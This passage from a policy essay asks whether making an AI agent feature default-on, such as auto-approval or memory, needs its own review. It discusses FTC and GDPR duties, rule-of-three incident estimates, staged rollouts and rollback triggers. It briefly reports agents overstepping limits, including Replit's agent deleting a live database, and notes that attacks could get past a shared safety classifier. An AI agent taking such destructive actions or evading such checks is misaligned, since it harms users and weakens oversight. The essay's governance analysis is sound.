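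Under that order, Facebook must get a user's express consent before it shares their non-public information with a third party in a way that materially exceeds their privacy settings. It must also explain the sharing clearly and prominently. A new default that overrode those settings would trigger this duty, and silence wouldn't count as consent. But the rule covers only sharing with third parties, so it wouldn't stop Meta from turning on an assistant's memory if the information stayed within the company. Even when Meta must ask for consent, it doesn't have to publish an assessment of the change.

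The FTC expanded the order in 2020. According to the FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause*, Meta must now conduct a privacy review of every new or modified product, service or practice before introducing it, and document how it decided to address the risks. A new default that changes what Meta does with personal information would almost certainly count as a modification. The Center for Digital Democracy (2025), an advocacy group, told the FTC in a letter that Meta's plan to use conversations with its AI for advertising and personalised content was "plainly" a new or modified practice, though this was not a ruling.

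The public doesn't normally see these reviews. Facebook must share them with its chief executive and an independent assessor, and with the FTC if the agency asks. So the FTC can find out afterwards what the company knew about a risk, but Facebook doesn't need the agency's permission to launch.

The FTC has proposed a stricter rule that would bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor had confirmed in writing that its privacy program complied with the order and had no material gaps, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*. This would let someone outside Meta delay a launch. But the assessor would vouch for the privacy program as a whole, so a badly chosen default could still get through. Meta has gone to court to stop the FTC from reopening the 2020 case, and in April 2026 the US government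 asked a judge to reject its latest attempt, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026).

All of these duties bind Meta alone. Anthropic could change Claude Code's default without considering them.

### Impact assessments in Europe

Article 35 of the GDPR applies to far more organisations. It covers any *controller*, meaning an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It must describe the planned use, explain why this is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and its measures against them.

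The controller must also review its assessment where necessary, at least when the risk changes. A new default can change the risk even if the software stays the same. Suppose 50,000 people opted in to an assistant's memory and the company then turned it on for 50 million. Many of them wouldn't know about the feature, and some of those people would discuss their health with the assistant. An assessment based on informed volunteers would no longer describe the people affected.

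If a company concludes that its safeguards are good enough, it normally doesn't have to show the assessment to anyone before the launch. Under Article 36 of the GDPR, it must consult the data protection authority first only if the assessment finds a high risk that the company can't sufficiently reduce. The authority can demand the assessment later. European regulators encourage companies to publish at least a summary, but the GDPR doesn't require it.

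In workplace software, the duty to review the change often falls on the customer. An employer normally decides how to use the personal data in its SharePoint files, so it is the data controller, and Microsoft handles the data on its behalf. When Microsoft turned on Copilot in SharePoint, European employers had about a month to work out whether the agent changed the risk to their staff and customers. Microsoft told administrators that no action was required, which was true of the software, but an employer might still have had to revise its risk assessment.

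AI developers' safety frameworks mostly tie reviews to dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also covers significant changes in how the company deploys a model, but it doesn't mention changes to default settings. The EU AI Act doesn't mention them either, and it requires reassessment of substantially modified systems only if they are high-risk, which coding agents and general assistants usually aren't.

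### Deleted files and unwanted purchases

In many cases, therefore, someone has to review the privacy risks, even if that person works for the company. The law often doesn't require anyone to review the risk of an agent's other mistakes. If an agent deletes a clinic's patient records, the loss is a personal data breach under the GDPR, and the clinic should have considered that risk in its impact assessment. The privacy rules don't cover an agent deleting a developer's unreleased game or buying the wrong laptop. The user may be able to claim compensation afterwards, but nobody had to review the new default before it caused the damage.

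Some outsiders do examine these risks. Hired testers such as Apollo Research can find faults before a launch, but they depend on the company for access and can't stop the launch. Independent researchers such as Rehberger choose their own questions, but they can test only what the company has already released.

Administrators are the closest to independent reviewers with real power, because they can refuse a feature for a whole organisation. Anthropic gave Enterprise administrators time to review auto mode's default, but individual subscribers have no administrator to review it for them.

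## Should the step to default-on be reviewed separately?

A preview mainly tests a feature on people who wanted it. Turning the feature on by default raises further questions about everyone else. The law seldom requires a company to answer them first, but a separate review could. Reviews take time, though, and if the old default is the more dangerous one, people stay exposed to it until the review is finished.

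### More people, and different people

The simplest argument for a separate review is that a new default can reach many times more people than the preview did. A fault that would have harmed a handful of volunteers can harm hundreds of users, so checks that were thorough enough for the preview may not be enough for the default.

Making a feature default-on brings its benefits as well as its risks to more people, but the new users will probably gain less on average than the volunteers, who opted in because they expected to gain a lot. A feature can therefore be worth its risk to the volunteers without being worth the same risk to everyone else. A review also becomes better value as the audience grows, because a month of testing costs about the same for nine million users as for 400,000.

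People who opt in may also be better prepared. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install themselves. One user had put it on a rented server so that it couldn't reach their files. Another warned that the default configuration let anyone who found the computer's internet address control the agent, and listed four things the owner had to do about it. Someone who gets an agent by default has less reason to look for such advice.

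The researchers point out that a risky default doesn't show up in the record of a task, because nothing goes wrong during the task. A company that studies only failed tasks from its preview would therefore miss the problem. The researchers recommend a narrow default that users can widen, but acknowledge that they can't show from their data that this would have prevented an incident.

New users could also face less risk than volunteers, who often use a product heavily and give it difficult work. Someone who asks an agent to rename a few holiday photos has less to lose. The company can't know which group faces more risk until it tests the feature on people who didn't volunteer.

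### What a clean preview can't rule out

Suppose a coding agent has 10 million users, and its maker offers auto-approval as a preview. Four per cent of them, or 400,000 people, turn it on and run 50 sessions each. Nobody has a serious incident, such as permanently losing important work, in any of the 20 million sessions.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the *rule of three* for such results. If an event hasn't happened in *n* trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*. If the chance of an incident is *p* per session, the chance of getting through *n* sessions without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *e*<sup>−*pn*</sup> when *p* is small. This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. For 20 million clean sessions, the limit is about 1.5 incidents per 10 million sessions.

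The maker then turns auto-approval on for everyone, and 90% of users keep it on. Those users run 450 million sessions over the same length of time.

| Group | Sessions | Upper limit per 10 million sessions | Incidents at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original volunteers | 20 million | 1.5 | 3 |
| New users, if their risk is the same | 430 million | 1.5 | 64.5 |
| New users, if their risk is three times as high | 430 million | 4.5 | 193.5 |

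The clean preview is thus compatible with up to about 68 serious incidents if everyone runs the same risk, or about 197 if new users run three times the risk. These figures are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. They assume the maker would have heard about every incident in the preview. If it hears about only half, both limits double.

The default produces 22.5 times as many sessions as the preview, and the limit is three times that ratio, or 67.5. A product with ten times as many users and a preview ten times as large would have the same ratio, and so the same limit. To lower it, the maker has to run a longer preview or expand the audience in smaller steps.

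But a separate review couldn't rule out rare harm either. To show with the same confidence that the default would cause no more than one incident in 450 million sessions, the company would need 1.35 billion sessions without an incident, three times as many as the default would produce. Requiring that proof would keep the feature off indefinitely. A reviewer can more reasonably ask the company to state how many incidents it would accept and why the feature is worth them.

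### Choice, attackers and the next default

When a default changes, people who don't notice run a risk they never chose. The company can fairly answer that it also chose the old default. It can't avoid choosing a default, but it can explain its choice and let people opt out.

Companies differ in how much they let users refuse AI review of actions. In mid-2026, Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Even under "Needs approval", an AI appeared to review some actions in the user's place, and users could prevent this only by taking the tool away from Claude. In Codex, the automatic reviewer had its own setting, and users could turn it off at any time.

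A shared default may also help attackers. If nine in ten users of a coding agent rely on the same classifier, an attack that gets past it could work against most of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends testing for failures across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. Its advice concerns systems in which several agents interact, so it supports this argument only indirectly.

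A strong objection to this argument is that a common setting is also easier to repair. Anthropic can improve auto mode's classifier for everyone at once, or turn the mode off from its own servers, but it can't rewrite the approval rules individual developers have made. An attacker could also exploit the old default, since most users approved nearly every prompt. The risk of giving attackers a common target is a good reason to test the classifier against attacks, but it adds little to the case for a separate review.

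A new default also affects the company's next change, which it can present as a small step from a setting people already accept. Wang, Li and Tian observed that agents' permissions tend to widen, because people click "always allow" and only two of the 21 products they examined let them narrow the permission again. They attribute a 2025 incident, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a live database, to permissions that were too broad for the task.

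If each of five new defaults raised the risk of harm by 10%, each step would look minor, but together they would raise it by 61%. Companies sometimes reverse a default, as Apple did with its news summaries. And a series of steps is harmless if each one makes people safer. A reviewer could guard against gradual increases in risk by comparing each new default with the original as well as with the one it replaces.

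### The case against a separate review

The best objection to the worked example is that it leaves out the harm that happens without auto-approval. Suppose manual approval leads to one serious incident in every 2 million sessions because people approve dangerous commands without reading them. In 450 million sessions, that would be 225 incidents, more than the 197 in the less favourable case above. The volunteers would have had about ten incidents with manual approval, so their clean record would be strong evidence for the change.

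Anthropic's tests of auto mode suggest that manual approval can be the more dangerous option. Gomes and McPeak make a similar argument about Cursor, an AI code editor, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

In that situation, delay does harm. If auto-approval would halve the 225 incidents, postponing it by the length of the preview would allow about 112 preventable ones. The company can avoid much of this delay by doing the review during the preview. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual subscribers five weeks after making it generally available, which would have left time for some outside scrutiny.

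A review can also become a formality. A product team that needs approval to launch will learn which answers get it approved, and Meta's former director of responsible innovation said that some of the company's self-assessments had this problem. Even an honest review fails if it measures the wrong thing. *Conservative Meta-Agent Search* (2026) describes a system that looks for better arrangements of AI agents and puts each one through a test, or gate, before adopting it. The paper warns that if the objective is wrong, "the gate faithfully certifies the wrong thing".

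How often people correct an agent could easily be the wrong measure to use. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), a proposal for giving agents more freedom one skill at a time, counts how many of an agent's recent outputs needed correction. It warns that a low count can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that Singapore's guidance on agents suggests monitoring both how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. Response time is useful because someone who approves a long command in half a second probably hasn't read it.

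A more practical objection is that a company can collect much of the missing evidence through a staged rollout, without a separate review. In the invented example, the maker could first turn auto-approval on for a random 10% of the people who hadn't volunteered. If about 860,000 of them kept it, they would run 43 million sessions. If their incident rate were three times the upper limit for volunteers, the maker should see about 19 incidents and could stop before the change reached everyone else. If it saw none, the upper limit for the remaining new users would fall from about 174 incidents to 27.

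A staged rollout works only if the stage lasts long enough and the maker finds out about the incidents. A rollout that stays at 10% for a day would produce far fewer than 43 million sessions. The Singapore Consensus recommends a gradual rollout "as in clinical trials" for studying AI's effects on mental health. Clinical trials also set rules in advance about which results should stop them. A staged rollout with such rules, and someone outside the product team to enforce them, would already do much of the job of a separate review.

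### Compared with what?

Whether a new default makes people safer depends on what they would otherwise do.

| New default | What people do without it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approval in a coding agent | Use the same agent and answer its prompts, or turn the prompts off | Harm under the mixture of settings that people actually use |
| Memory that draws on all past chats | Use the older memory, or repeat information themselves | The narrower memory for some users, and no memory for others |
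| An agent that reorganises shared documents | Reorganise them by hand, or leave them alone | Employees' own mistakes and the time they spend |
| A searchable archive of everything on the screen | Keep no such archive | No risk from an archive, because none exists |

The right comparison can differ between users of the same product. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in most Claude apps, users who had been approving the assistant's actions one by one were in much the same position as developers with permission prompts. But if the new default leads people who had only asked questions to start handing over tasks, any risk of an accident is additional, and evidence about approval fatigue can't justify it because they weren't approving anything before.

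The case for a separate review is therefore strongest when people would otherwise go without the feature, because waiting is then less convenient for them but no less safe. For auto-approval, a quick review during the preview makes more sense than a long one afterwards.

### What a review would check

The company should first write down its comparison, including which users it covers and how much harm the company would accept. It could then test the feature on users chosen at random from those who haven't opted in. The sample should include beginners and people without backups, because a rare problem among them could go unnoticed in an overall average.

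*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lists evidence that a team could collect before giving an agent more freedom, including how often people override or reject its work, how often it breaks a policy, and any incident reports. A person then signs off on the change. A company could use the same records to review a new default setting, as long as it reported users who had opted in separately from other users.

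A reviewer should also check that the feature stays off for users who had turned it off. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of how companies push AI features on users, found that turning off an AI feature in Google Play isn't permanent. The simplest test is to create an account with each possible old setting, install the update and check the setting afterwards. Outsiders can run this test only if they know what the settings were meant to be. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined 30 AI products and found that only 40% of their privacy settings and actions had a documented default.

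Some uses need exceptions to default-on settings. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, wants AI financial products to start with the most restrictive privacy settings and ask users to opt in to each feature. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations with its health-data configuration, but exceptions for certain customers don't protect a freelancer who handles equally sensitive information on an ordinary plan.

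Exceptions for certain actions would protect both. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority first published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in January. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the updated framework includes case studies that rank an agent's actions by the severity of potential harm, reversibility and whether people can realistically supervise them. The agent isn't allowed to take actions in the highest tier at all.

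The company also needs a rollback trigger, a result that makes it restore the old default. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, makes it much harder to increase an agent's autonomy than to reduce it. It recommends that an agent complete three to eight work cycles at one level, with no critical errors during the evaluation, before moving to the next. Any team member can move the agent down immediately, without formal approval. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, reduces autonomy automatically if a measure of the agent's work crosses a set threshold, for example after a model upgrade.

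A product with millions of users can't copy these rules exactly. It may have a critical error somewhere every week, so a trigger that allowed none would keep switching the default back and forth. The company would do better to set a maximum rate of critical errors in advance and give a small group outside the product team the power to roll back the default if errors exceed it. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) suggests a useful principle for that group: a person must authorise each increase in autonomy, but a reduction needs no authorisation. The rollback should leave the feature on for people who deliberately chose it.

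Outside testing could be a condition of making a feature default-on. Feng, McDonald and Zhang, whose five levels of autonomy describe the user's role, also propose *autonomy certificates*. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent operates at a certain level and no higher. The body would run its own tests and certify the agent up to that level. The developer would need to renew the certificate after changing the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment.

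Autonomy certificates would miss many changes of default. A certificate covers the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, so one issued for Claude Code during the preview could already have covered auto mode. Anthropic could then have made auto mode the default in August without renewing the certificate, because the maximum level hadn't changed. To catch such changes, the certificate would also have to record the level at which new users start.

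*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim et al., 2025) proposes regulating what users see and control. It examines 22 agent systems and identifies six protective designs, such as a way to interrupt the agent and a memory that users can edit. Many of these make products easier to use, so companies already have reasons to include them. The researchers still want rules, so that companies don't remove the protections for convenience, under market pressure or because of an A/B test. Government AI safety institutes and independent evaluators would check compliance. If the rules also covered default settings, a company couldn't keep a protection in the menus but turn it off by default.

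### Alternatives to a review

A forced choice would let users decide for themselves. Thareja and colleagues ask each user of PegasusAI Studio, the scientific computing service whose developers kept approval prompts on, whether the service may record the text of their conversations. Neither answer is preselected, and the question reappears until the user picks one. If the service can't read the setting, it treats the user as having refused.

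Other companies could ask in more detail. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) asked participants to choose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of eight things an assistant might do. The questions distinguished between paying a small fee needed to finish a task and buying an optional extra that the user hadn't requested. Users can't make that distinction with a single switch for the whole agent, although many people would probably rush through eight questions when setting up a new program.

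*Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) examines a similar choice for website owners, who can signal that AI companies shouldn't train on their content. Defaults set by vendors accounted for 15% to 78% of the opt-outs. Most owners make no choice when there is no default. The study concludes that a disclosed default protects the most websites, while a question during set-up gives better evidence of what the owner wants.

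Requiring users to choose a setting works better for some features than others. People can judge whether they want an assistant to remember their conversations, because that depends on their own preferences, but they are poorly placed to judge whether a classifier catches more dangerous commands than they would themselves. If a company knows the answer and still makes users choose, it is mostly shifting responsibility to them.

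A company could also give different users different defaults. If it turned auto-approval on only for experienced developers, manual prompts would go to beginners, who may benefit least from them because they are probably worse at recognising dangerous commands. The environment the agent runs in may be a better basis for the default than the user's experience. A coding agent could start with auto-approval when it runs in a sandbox on a project with a backup, and ask more often when it can reach live systems. The company would then have to detect those conditions reliably and explain why the same agent behaves differently on two computers.

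Turning on only reversible actions by default would make the step smaller. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that work freely under normal conditions but stop before irreversible operations, when they handle sensitive data or when their confidence is low. Wang, Li and Tian cite RTBAS, an experimental system that requires approval only when it rates the risk as high. In controlled tests, it prevented every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, but none of the products Wang, Li and Tian examined had adopted it by April 2026.

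It isn't always obvious which actions are reversible. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, but an agent may not know whether there is one. A hundred small edits may each be easy to undo but hard to untangle together. The Singapore Consensus mentions an "undo stack" as one solution, which groups an agent's actions so that the user can reverse them as a unit. Reading is a harder case. It changes nothing on the computer, but an agent that has read a private message can repeat it elsewhere, and that disclosure can't be undone.
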